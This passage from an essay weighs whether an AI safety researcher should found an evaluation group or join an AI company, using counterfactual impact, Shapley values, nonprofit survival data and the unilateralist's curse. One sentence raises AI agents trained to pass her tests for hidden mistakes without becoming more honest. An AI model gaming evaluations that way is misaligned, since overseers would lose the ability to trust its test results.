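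Much of her project may not need that protection. METR once said that its priority was the science of evaluation, and that a government, another outside group or a company's own team could use its methods. The researcher could develop her tests inside the AI company, using its computing power and newest models, and let outside auditors run them. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors would probably welcome good tests from any source. She would need the company's permission to publish her tests and should ask for it before accepting the job.

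If the researcher wants to judge the company's models herself, the choice depends mostly on access. In a hypothetical case, a model has ten serious flaws. The company's safety team finds eight and managers fix half of those, which leaves six. If she joins the team and it finds nine, managers fix 4.5 on average, 0.5 more than without her. If she instead works outside the company, finds 40% of the remaining six and gets three-quarters of those fixed by publishing them, she adds 1.8 fixes.

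These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that publicity influences managers more than an internal memo does. If the company restricts her access so much that she finds only 10% of the remaining flaws, her gain falls to 0.45, slightly less than she would achieve as an employee. Before founding an evaluation group, she should therefore find out what access AI companies would give an unknown team of four.

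## How much of a new organization's work would have happened anyway?

The ten-flaws example included only the researcher's own effect. An evaluation group would also need three colleagues and a grant, which could do some good elsewhere. If she turns down the AI company, it may hire someone who finds nearly as many flaws as she would. A fair comparison has to include what these other people would do in each case.

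### What does founding add?

Suppose her project has a 20% chance of producing 100 units of useful safety work and an 80% chance of producing 5. Its expected output is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24 units.

The researcher's three colleagues would have produced 8 units in other jobs, and the funder could have spent the grant on something else worth 4 units. Subtracting both leaves 12. The 8 units don't include what the researcher herself would have produced at the AI company, because that job is the alternative she is comparing with founding.

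Suppose there is also a 50% chance that another group would have started the same project and done it just as well. In that case she adds nothing, so her expected contribution falls to 6.

Halving is correct only if the other group drops its plan when she starts, and its people and money then do as much good elsewhere as hers would have. If the other group goes ahead anyway and the two together achieve no more than one would have, she loses 12. She adds 12 when there is no rival, so on average she adds nothing. A second attempt usually has some value because the first may fail, but she should find out about rivals before she starts.

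The deductions for staff and money depend on where she finds them. Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that recruits people to found charities and now belongs to the organization Ambitious Impact, says in *Why founding charities is one of the highest impact things* (2018) that founders who hire and raise money only among effective altruists have to consider where those people would otherwise have worked or donated. Founders who bring in outsiders have much less to subtract. If the researcher's colleagues came from ordinary software jobs and her money came from a new donor, the deductions might total 3 units instead of 12, and founding would then add 10.5 units.

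The deduction for money may also be lower than it used to be. Coefficient Giving wrote in a May 2026 hiring announcement that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A grant to the researcher might therefore displace little other spending. But someone at Coefficient would have to investigate her proposal, so she should subtract the value of whatever that person would have investigated instead.

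Not every organization in the same area is a rival. Charity Entrepreneurship gives the example of GiveWell, which recommends charities for their cost-effectiveness. Its founders could have decided that Charity Navigator, an older charity-rating service, was enough, or they could have joined it and tried to change it. Charity Entrepreneurship thought that would have been far less efficient. The researcher should discount her expected impact for groups that would run similar tests about as well, but not for groups that only describe their work in similar words.

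If a funder defines the project and recruits a founder to lead it, she is replaceable in much the same way as an employee, since the funder could ask someone else. But there may be no one else to ask. Coefficient said it wanted to see dozens of new projects and had received no good applications for many of the gaps it had identified.

### What does taking the post add?

Suppose the post at the AI company is worth 10 units over two years if the researcher takes it, and 7 if the runner-up does. By taking it, she adds 3 units in the post itself, but her total effect also includes the value of whatever the runner-up does instead.

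| If she turns the post down | If she takes it, the runner-up's other work is worth | Taking the post adds |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up gets it | 0 | 3 |
| The runner-up gets it | 3 | 6 |
| The runner-up gets it | 7 | 10 |
| It stays empty | – | 10 |

If *p* is the chance that the employer would fill the post without her, and *r* is what the runner-up would produce elsewhere, taking the post adds 10 − *p*(7 − *r*) units. If the runner-up would leave the field, *r* is 0, and founding, which adds 6 units, is better only if *p* is more than 57%. If *r* is 3, taking the post is at least as good as founding for any value of *p*.

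Many posts stay empty for a while before someone fills them. If the runner-up would start six months late, the researcher adds 2.5 units during the gap and another 2.25 by outperforming the runner-up over the remaining 18 months. The total of 4.75 is still less than founding adds, before counting anything the runner-up does elsewhere.

According to Coefficient's hiring announcement, when a strong candidate declines its offer, the post often stays empty, leaving "just one fewer grantmaker" rather than a slightly worse one. Coefficient routinely hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

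This was a recruitment advertisement, and readers challenged it. One of them, who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, could immediately name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He didn't understand why Coefficient found it so hard to hire people who could approve such grants. Coefficient replied that it often hired people straight out of university, but could take on only so many before it needed more managers. It said it also wanted staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on recruiting founders, which takes much more time per dollar than responding to applications.

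The exchange shows that a position can stay empty even when many capable people want it. It is weak evidence about a research job at a large AI company, which can offer more money and probably has a longer list of suitable candidates. The researcher could ask the hiring manager what would happen if she declined. Managers trying to recruit her have a reason to exaggerate how much they need her, so she should also ask how long the position has been open and whether the last hiring round left any positions unfilled.

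### How career advice on replaceability changed

80,000 Hours did a lot to popularize this kind of reasoning. Its early example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't become a surgeon, somebody else would probably have performed many of them, so she saves fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours sometimes went further and suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero. It also used the argument to partly defend taking jobs that might do harm.

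80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) withdrew the stronger claims. The argument proves that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, who is then free to do good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologized because its earlier advice might have put people off working at high-impact organizations, including 80,000 Hours.

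Some effective altruists then concluded that replaceability hardly mattered. If the displaced candidate does equally valuable work elsewhere, the person who took the job can count its full value, as in the third row of the table. Others objected that good applicants were struggling to find any comparable job, which brings the answer closer to the first row.

Both views can be right for different people in AI safety. A junior researcher who takes a job may displace someone who then can't find another in the field, because so many fellows compete for so few openings. A senior researcher more often fills a job that would have stayed empty, or displaces someone whom another employer badly wants. So taking a job probably adds more if the researcher is senior, although senior researchers are also likely to have better chances as founders.

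The runner-up for a job may also have different priorities from the person hired. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a competitive job may mostly end up advancing the goals of the people she displaced. If an AI safety researcher takes a job and the runner-up works on animal welfare instead, the researcher should value that work according to how much she thinks it matters compared with AI safety.

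### Who gets the credit when several people are needed?

The counterfactual impacts of people who work together can add up to more than they achieved as a team. Suppose the researcher and a co-founder would produce 12 units together, while alone she would produce 4 and he would produce 2. Her counterfactual impact is 10, because the total would fall from 12 to 2 without her. His is 8, because it would fall to 4 without him. These add up to 18, which is 6 more than the team produced.

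The sum of everyone's counterfactual impact can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact on whether the world got calculus. The same is true of two groups that are equally ready to start the same organization.

The Shapley value divides credit among people so that their shares add up to the total value they produce together. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the group could have formed.

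| Order of joining | She adds | He adds |
|---|---|---|
| She joins first | 4 | 8 |
| He joins first | 10 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 5 |

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result among its contributors, the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Its supporters worry that people who each maximize their own counterfactual impact can do worse as a group. Suppose two co-founders could each run a separate project worth 10, or run one together worth 15. If each assumes the other has already chosen the joint project, each calculates that joining adds 15 while working alone adds 10. Both join, and they produce 15 in total instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for only 7.5 from the joint project, so they work separately.

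But suppose the co-founder really can't back out. The researcher now chooses between a total of 15 and a total of 10, since his half of the project is worthless without her. If she still credits herself with only 7.5 for the joint project, she will choose the worse option. Critics of the Shapley value also give the example of a choice between a project worth 3 that somebody else is almost certain to do and a project worth 1 that nobody else will do. A person who splits the credit for the first project gets 1.5 and picks it, although she adds almost nothing.

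Defenders of the Shapley value reply that both examples misapply it, because decisions other people have already made should count as fixed. With that correction, it recommends the joint project in the first example, just as counterfactual reasoning does. But it is often unclear which decisions are fixed. Funders and founders deal with each other repeatedly, and a funder that seems committed this year may change its plans if others always rely on it to pay.

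The counterfactual comparison works better for the researcher's own choice, provided she first asks her possible co-founders, rivals and funders what they intend to do. A few people who share a goal can discuss their options and choose the plan with the highest total, 20 rather than 15, without a formula for credit.

The Shapley value is more useful for judging claims about past success. If a funder, an incubator and a founder were all essential to an organization that produced 12 units of impact, each can truthfully report a counterfactual impact of 12, and a donor who adds up their reports will count 36.

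The Shapley value also shows why Hobbhahn's surplus of talent matters. When many capable people have nothing to do, most of the credit goes to whoever creates jobs for them. Suppose someone creates a post worth 12 units, and three equally good people who would otherwise be idle apply for it. The creator gets 9 units and each applicant gets 1. With only one suitable applicant, the creator and the applicant get 6 each.

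### How often do new organizations survive?

The founding estimate depends heavily on the 20% chance of a major success. At 10%, founding would add 1.25 units, less than taking even an easily filled post. At 30%, it would add 10.75, more than taking a post that would otherwise stay empty. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely for an organization that doesn't exist yet, so the researcher should start from the track records of other new organizations.

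The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed US private-sector workplaces that opened in March 2013. FactCheck.org's article *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* (2015) reports how many nonprofits that became tax-exempt in 2005 were still active ten years later. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a study of charities that filed tax returns between 1989 and 2003. Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with Ambitious Impact's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, reports how many of the charities Ambitious Impact started closed in their first two years.

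| New organizations | Surviving after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US private-sector workplaces | 69% | 51% | 35% |
| Professional, scientific and technical workplaces | 66% | 46% | 31% |
| US nonprofits that became tax-exempt in 2005 | no figure | no figure | 64% |
| US charities that filed tax returns, 1989–2003 | no figure | 88% | 83% |
| Ambitious Impact's charities | about 75% | no figure | no figure |

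Nonprofits seem to last much longer than businesses, but part of the difference comes from how researchers count them. A charity can stay on the official list while doing very little. Fewer than one in four of the public charities from 2005 filed a return with financial information in 2015. The figures for 1989 to 2003 also omit unreported closures, which the tax authorities discovered when they purged their list in 2011 and 2012. But some charities that disappeared had merged or finished what they set out to do.

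Harrison and Oxley (2025), in *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth*, tried to correct for missed filings and included the smallest groups. They still found that only 1 to 2% of US nonprofits closed each year, while new ones added 4 to 5%. They concluded that the sector keeps growing more because so few organizations close than because people start too many.

Survival is a poor measure of a charity's success, because a mediocre charity can continue for as long as its donors are satisfied, while a business that nobody wants to buy from eventually runs out of money. Kagel said that a quarter of her charities closed within two years, and added, "I think that number could be higher!"

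AI safety has no comparable survival figures. MATS reports that about 10% of its fellows from before 2025 founded an AI safety organization, but those fellows were highly selected, and the figure doesn't measure how often they succeeded. Perhaps a few dozen AI safety organizations start each year and only a few have much impact, but this is a guess.

### How much do the successes add?

A few successes can account for most of the value. Of all the companies Y Combinator had funded, five made up about a quarter of the combined value, and roughly the top 8% made up nearly all of it. Ambitious Impact (AIM) expected a similar pattern when it began training people to found companies and donate the proceeds. It estimated that these founders could donate an average of $1 million a year each, with a median of $130,000. Baas and T.K. (2026) report in *AIM’s Founding to Give Program* that the organization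 won't run another round for now. Within two years, it had trained 38 founders, who launched 24 companies, but that is too little time to test the forecast.

*After launch how are CE charities progressing* reported in 2023 that 40% of the 23 charities Charity Entrepreneurship had launched matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were having some impact but less than that, or it was too early to tell. The remaining 20% had closed or might close.

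Several readers doubted these numbers. One called the success rates "implausibly good". Another asked whether the evaluation was circular, since the program chooses ideas it estimates are highly effective and then uses similar estimates to judge the results. The program replied that outside evaluators such as GiveWell provide a better test. It also argued that success is easier for charities than for start-ups, because few charities compete on impact and one with a budget of $1 million can count as a success.

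Charity Entrepreneurship's *Summary of our charities' impact* also estimates that the average co-founder does about as much good as someone who donates $380,000 a year to the most effective charities, and that the best third appear to do four times as much. If both figures are averages, the best third alone would account for 133% of the total, so the other two-thirds would, oddly, have to average about minus $190,000 a year.

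That is possible. In June 2023 the program gave a similar estimate of $338,000 to $414,000 and explained that it compared founders with what they would have achieved in another high-impact job, so a founder whose charity does little could easily come out below zero. But Charity Entrepreneurship calls its estimates "very rough best guesses", and the two numbers may use different methods. The organization was also recruiting founders at the time.

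These figures also come from a different kind of work. Charity Entrepreneurship first looks for a program with good evidence behind it, such as persuading governments to ban lead paint, and then finds people to run it. The researcher has her own idea and no trial showing that it works. Charity Entrepreneurship's founders also have many poor countries to choose from, while AI safety founders often compete for the same senior people and the same funder. So the 40% success rate is probably too high for her, and I would not use the $380,000 to estimate what she would add.

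### Does a failed organization really cost little?

Hobbhahn thought failures would do the field little harm because most of the employees would otherwise have done no safety work. The example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the project fails and produces 5 units, and no rival would have taken on the project.

| | Idle staff, easily filled post | Scarce staff, hard-to-fill post |
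|---|---|---|
| What the organization produced | 5 | 5 |
| What the colleagues would have done | −0 | −8 |
| What the grant would have done | −1 | −4 |
| What the founder would have added in the job | −3 | −10 |
| Net effect | +1 | −17 |

Hobbhahn's claim holds in the first column, where even a failed organization does slightly more good than the alternative, but it is far from true in the second. Because experienced staff are now so scarce, senior researchers whose organization fails would probably have done much more good elsewhere. A few recent fellows with no other offers may still lose almost nothing by trying.

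In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn also considered the objection that new organizations would keep people away from the leading AI companies, where they could do more. He replied that these companies could hire such people away if they wanted them, because they have more money, status and computing power. His reply works for an employee whom a company already knows and wants. A founder is harder to hire away, because she may not want to break her promises to her staff and funders.

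A new organization can also make work harder for existing ones. *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* warns that supporting many more founders can double the competition for money, talent and mentors. Y Combinator can accept weaker companies as long as its total returns rise, even if the average return falls. Charitable donations are more limited, and donors don't reliably give to the best projects, so a weak new charity may take money from a stronger one.

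The field can still learn from an organization that fails. Kagel described the Maternal Health Initiative, a charity based on extensive research about helping women after childbirth. When its staff collected their own data, they found that earlier studies had tracked the wrong outcomes, and the charity closed. Other people now know not to repeat the idea. But when co-founders fall out, which Kagel said was a common cause of failure, nobody learns whether their idea was any good. AI safety projects also rarely have outcomes as measurable as a health program's, so founders may be unsure why their project failed.

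The loss depends largely on how long a failing organization continues. Kagel considered the real failures to be organizations with "middling impact for too long", because their staff and money could have gone to better projects. If the loss of 17 units builds up evenly over two years, closing after six months would reduce it to about 4, while continuing for four years would double it to 34.

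## If nobody fills a gap, is it overlooked or best left alone?

A founder who works on something nobody else is doing doesn't have to discount their impact for the work of others, and the easiest problems are still unsolved. But an area can also be empty because the work is impossible, or because people who looked at it earlier decided it would do harm.

### How much more does a founder add in a neglected area?

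The usual argument for neglected areas assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt explains in *Areas of endeavour* why this might be so. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one month of work each, ten that take ten months and ten that take 100 months, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish the first ten after 10 months of work, the next ten after another 100 and the last ten after another 1,000. Each group is worth the same but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

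If returns are logarithmic, going from *n* people to *n* + 1 adds ln((*n* + 1)/*n*). The third person therefore adds 0.405, about 20 times as much as the fifty-first, who adds 0.0198.

Cotton-Barratt found that this pattern doesn't depend much on how researchers choose their problems. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns fall only a little more slowly. In one of his examples, extra work after 1,000 units of effort was worth about a quarter as much as after 200 units, while logarithmic returns would give a fifth. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he compared the prediction with real data, including drug approvals and historical research progress, and found support for it.

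He also warned that the approximation can fail at the beginning of a field, where many founders work. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula can't be applied to an area with nobody in it. One fix is to use ln(1 + *n*) instead. The researcher's four-person team would then add 1.61 in an empty area and 0.076 in an area that already has 50 people, a ratio of about 21 to 1.

But suppose work in the empty area achieves nothing until ten people are doing it. Her team of four would then achieve nothing unless six more people joined. Similarly, raising spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million in early 2020 would have achieved almost nothing directly, because delivering a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. Early work can still be worthwhile if it attracts others. A 5% chance of attracting the other six people would make her team about as useful in the empty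 area as in the crowded one.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether returns to charitable work usually diminish. A company whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its competitors and expand until that advantage runs out. A charity in the same position may never convince donors to pay for the expansion, so it can remain at a size where each extra person would add more than the last. Political work can also have increasing returns, since a campaign that persuades only 40% of a legislature can't pass a law.

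### What do funders say is missing?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team and posts online as lukeprog, thinks the field has a great many gaps. He wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them. His examples included:

- policy work in important countries that few safety groups cover
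- better model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave
- software to help AI companies detect and block theft of their models
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior in everyday use
- better reporting of AI incidents
- technology for checking whether countries keep to an AI treaty.

People were already working on some of these, but not at the scale or sophistication he wanted. In May 2026 he added a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for monitoring AI systems' written reasoning, and more specialized outside auditors. He again listed technology for verifying agreements, so that gap had apparently stayed open. The researcher's tests for agents that hide their mistakes would fit with the detection tools or the auditors.

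Another funder has since offered money for something close to the first item. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. This overlap is only modest evidence that the two funders saw the same gap independently, because Astralis's head of AI strategy used to work at Coefficient.

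Muehlhauser blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. Coefficient has responded with active grantmaking, in which it recruits founders and reshapes each project around the founder's strengths and views. He thought this had gone very well so far, although he was judging his own organization's work. By May 2026 Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to give staff more time for active grantmaking. Some of the people who help decide what is missing are fairly junior. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship for junior grantmakers whose possible tasks include planning new organizations.

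Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, part of its public call for founders, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and points out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving also thinks that many people, especially at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. If that is right, the researcher has a reason to hesitate before accepting her job offer.

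Founders had a much harder time in 2023. Cotra held new organizations to a higher bar, had no team to help her assess technical safety grants, and held off on inviting applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. An idea may therefore have gone unfunded in 2023 only because no grantmaker had time to consider it.

That explanation is weaker now. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. But staff time is still the main limit on Coefficient's work, so good ideas from less famous people may have to wait.

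### Are founders really scarce?

In spring 2026, Żurek, who analyzed the job listings, also reviewed what people had published about the field's hiring needs and found no solid data showing that AI safety has too few founders. The claims she found relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information. She knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising applicants. She guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it might instead have enough of them and too little support, particularly for people without the research background that gives a founder credibility.

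Muehlhauser's experience doesn't settle this. He may receive few good applications for the projects he wants while incubators turn away capable people with other ideas. In that case, Coefficient would have less need to find new founders than to interest existing ones in different projects.

A related objection is that funders should give good existing organizations enough money before recruiting people to start new ones. A reader who replied to Coefficient's hiring announcement named five organizations as underfunded, including METR, Apollo and MATS. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave several reasons why a good one might still want money. It might be trying to diversify its funders or waiting for Coefficient to investigate its request. Or its extra spending might do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options.

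Only the last of these is a reason to prefer new projects, and we would expect it if returns are logarithmic. An organization waiting for Coefficient to review its request doesn't benefit if grantmakers spend their time looking for founders.

The existing organizations that Coefficient favors now have less reason to complain. Besides making its large grant to Redwood, Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch over the previous four years.

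New organizations can sometimes grow large from very small grants. In August 2023, four donors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), it grew and later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose the case to advertise its program, so it isn't typical. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for early-stage AI projects, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

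### Why does a gap stay open?

Suppose two areas look equally important to a researcher, but one has 40 people and the other has four. Under logarithmic returns, she would add about ten times as much in the smaller area. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* shows that this depends on why the other people chose their areas. If they shared her goals and knew how important each area really was, they would have kept moving to the smaller one until an extra person added the same amount in both. The smaller area would then have a tenth of the people because it was a tenth as important, and she would add no more there than in the larger one. She would add even less in an area with nobody in it.

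Real funders and researchers are less well informed than that, but they may still know something she doesn't. If the smaller area turns out to be only 30% as important as it looked, she would still add three times as much there as in the larger one, rather than ten.

A better strategy is to look for work that others avoid for reasons unrelated to its impact. For example, it may bring little prestige, require a citizen of a particular country, or have no paying customers. Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in AI safety start-ups, acknowledges in *How profits can drive AI safety* that markets alone probably won't deal with some of the gravest dangers, such as AI systems with the wrong goals. Commercial founders will therefore tend to leave some important gaps open.

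A gap may stay open because nobody has noticed it, because nobody able to fill it was free, because the work can't be done, or because others judged it harmful. The table gives made-up values for trying to fill a gap in each case. The last two columns show how likely each explanation might seem to the researcher before she knows anything about the gap, and after she learns that an informed funder is looking for a founder to fill it.

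| Why the gap is open | Value of trying | Knowing nothing | Funder is looking for a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | +10 | 25% | 5% |
| Nobody able was free | +10 | 25% | 75% |
| It can't be done | −2 | 25% | 15% |
| It would do harm | −20 | 25% | 5% |
| **Expected value** | | **−0.5** | **+6.7** |

The funder's search makes it much more likely that the project only lacked the right person. It doesn't prove the work is possible, since funders can want things that nobody knows how to build. Even in the last column, the 5% chance of harm lowers the expected value by 1 unit, more than three times as much as the 15% chance that the work can't be done.

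The researcher would probably learn most from people who considered the same project and decided against it. They are hard to find because people rarely write about organizations they chose not to start.

### What is the unilateralist's curse?

Suppose ten people could each start the same project, which would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Even if all ten mean well and most judge correctly, the project goes ahead if the most optimistic person approves it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

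Bostrom and colleagues suggested three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each person can demand a stronger case than they would if only they could act. In one version of the model, a single person should act on any estimate above zero, but with four people, each should act only if their estimate is more than one standard deviation of the estimation error above zero. People can also let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. In the example with ten people, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about once in 7,000 cases.

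The unilateralist's curse is weaker if people ask why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers a group in which anyone can publish a paper that might be dangerous. If 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether it is harmful, and each acts only on their own judgment, there is a 99% chance that someone will publish a harmful paper.

A more careful person realizes that her decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that they think the paper is harmful. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, their silence isn't evidence about the paper, and she might as well publish. In the post's solution, each person who favors publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the group then publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time and a good one 82% of the time. A majority vote would lead to the right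 decision on either kind of paper about 98% of the time. Few founders would decide at random, so the practical lesson is to talk to the other people who could have started the project.

A founder who needs a grant also has to convince a funder. If a single funder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the 65% chance in the first example falls to 6.5%. With 13 such funders, any of which could pay for it alone, the chance rises to 49%. A founder whom 12 funders have turned down should therefore take their reasons seriously even if the thirteenth says yes.

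Having only one funder has risks too. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A dominant funder that misjudges a good project can stop it almost as effectively as someone with a veto.

### Does the curse apply to AI safety organizations?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, because they risk losing friends, funding and promotions if they don't, and that improving on the usual way of doing things is hard. The post lists people who acted alone and did great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm rather than a general rule against acting alone.

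Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it was unclear whether more conformity would have helped in the past, but they suspected that people remember lone successes better than lone failures.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, took a position between these two. He thought most new ventures don't need special caution, because society has other ways to catch mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are there to detect those effects. The curse matters more for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI involved all three.

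By that standard, most AI safety projects are fairly safe to try. A group that replicates other people's experiments can waste money, but its funders can stop paying. Other projects are harder to undo. If the researcher published her tests for hidden mistakes, an AI company could train its agents to pass them without making the agents more honest, and she couldn't take the tests back. She should ask METR or Apollo whether anyone has built similar tests and kept them private.

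### Would encouraging founders lead to harmful companies?

In his reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka predicted that if the field encouraged young people to start AI safety organizations, they would by default build "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" and sell them to large AI companies. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and an environment is a set of such tasks. Better environments can make AI systems more capable whether or not they make them safer. Habryka guessed that the new organizations would make things worse, though he wasn't confident.

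Kidd replied that he knew of only two such firms that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka answered that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within one to two years. That deadline falls between November 2026 and November 2027, so it is too early to say who was right.

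The count also leaves out how much harm each firm does. With two harmful firms and 150 helpful organizations, encouraging founders does more harm than good only if the average harmful firm does more than 75 times as much harm as the average helpful organization does good. That would be extraordinary for a small supplier of training data but quite possible for a major AI developer. Habryka thought the central examples of AI safety founders were the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, while Kidd's were the founders of Redwood, METR and similar groups. If the three AI developers belong in the count, their effects, good or bad, could easily outweigh everyone else's.

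One commenter on Kidd's post concluded that AI safety founders should be more risk-averse than commercial ones. An investor can't lose more than she puts into a start-up. If she puts 1 unit into each of ten start-ups, she comes out 11 units ahead even if nine fail completely and the tenth gains 20. An AI safety funder's losses aren't limited this way. If eight of its ten grants lose 1 unit each, one gains 20 and one does 30 units of harm, the total is a loss of 18 units.

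Kidd thought few safety start-ups could do that much damage, because so many people already work on making AI more capable. He named a new frontier AI company and a "toxic advocacy org" as exceptions. His argument has some support if progress in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. If 100 times as many people work on AI capabilities as on safety, four extra people would then add about a hundredth as much to capabilities as to safety. But this assumes they do ordinary work, and a founder who discovers a much better way to build AI could have a far larger effect.

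### What does the OpenAI grant show?

The best-known safety grant that may have done harm went to OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) granted it $30 million over three years and received a seat on its board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group and has since become a leading developer of advanced AI. A reader of Coefficient's 2026 hiring announcement wrote that, in hindsight, the grant looked "fairly terrible".

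How much harm the grant did depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had other wealthy backers and might have developed in much the same way. The OpenAI Foundation may also give an estimated $250 million for AI safety in 2026, more than eight times the grant. But that money wouldn't make up for even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

Since OpenAI already existed, the grant is mainly evidence about how well funders foresee harm. Open Philanthropy cared about safety and could influence OpenAI through a board seat, but it still couldn't prevent the outcome that its critics regret. A careful funder's approval is therefore not enough for a would-be founder to conclude that a project is harmless.

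### Are safety start-ups different?

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, by staff of the consulting firm AE Studio and others, addresses the worry that safety start-ups would advance AI capabilities. It argues that they would add a negligible amount to the enormous investment in AI and might attract people who would otherwise ignore safety. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities.

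One of the post's co-authors guessed, without publishing a calculation, that such restraint slowed capabilities by at most 5% and probably halved safety progress. AE Studio planned to create start-ups of its own, so it had a stake in the argument.

Commercial pressure could do harm more gradually. One serious worry in the post is that customers will pay for methods that work on today's AI but fail on more capable systems. A commenter expected many start-ups to try to sell themselves to a large AI company, which would give them a reason not to publish their discoveries. The researcher might then turn down the AI company's job and spend two years building something that the same company buys and keeps private.

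The firms that Ralston invests in seem less risky than the ones Habryka feared. Lucid Computing verifies where in the world an AI system is running, and the AI Underwriting Company writes insurance standards for AI agents. But these are one investor's picks, and he offers no measure of whether they have made AI safer.

### Does growth attract people who game selection?

Kidd argued that a growing field could protect its quality by setting high standards for grants and training programs. Habryka thought this would become harder as the field grew. He thought rejected applicants would learn to look suitable and come to feel entitled to the field's money, and that in the worst case groups of them would try to weaken the field's judgment to get in. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards.

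Suppose a funder approves 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. The first row shows a small field. In the second row, the field has grown, but all the added proposals are bad. In the third, people with bad proposals have also learned to write better applications, so the funder approves 20% of bad proposals.

| | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Share rejected | Good share of funded projects |
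|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field | 100 | 100 | 55% | 89% |
| Larger field | 100 | 900 | 83% | 47% |
| Larger field, better imitation | 100 | 900 | 74% | 31% |

In both larger fields, the funder rejects a greater share of proposals than before and still ends up with worse projects. But the example assumes that growth brings in no good proposals. If the larger field had 500 good and 500 bad ones, the funder would support five times as many good projects, and 89% of the projects it supported would still be good. Kidd expected something closer to this, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. He thought growth would be worthwhile even if average quality fell.

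Kidd hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards at MATS, though he said it might come with time. MATS had also become stricter about mentors, accepting 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026 compared with all of them in summer 2022. As the table shows, a higher rejection rate can't settle the question.

Habryka wanted founders to show good strategic judgment by writing publicly, or to learn it from someone who does, because a safety organization has no market to correct its mistakes. Kidd didn't think founders needed to publish original research, but he agreed that more of them should post their plans for discussion. Posting plans could also reduce the unilateralist's curse, since someone who had considered the same project and dropped it could explain why.

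## How do short AI timelines change the choice?

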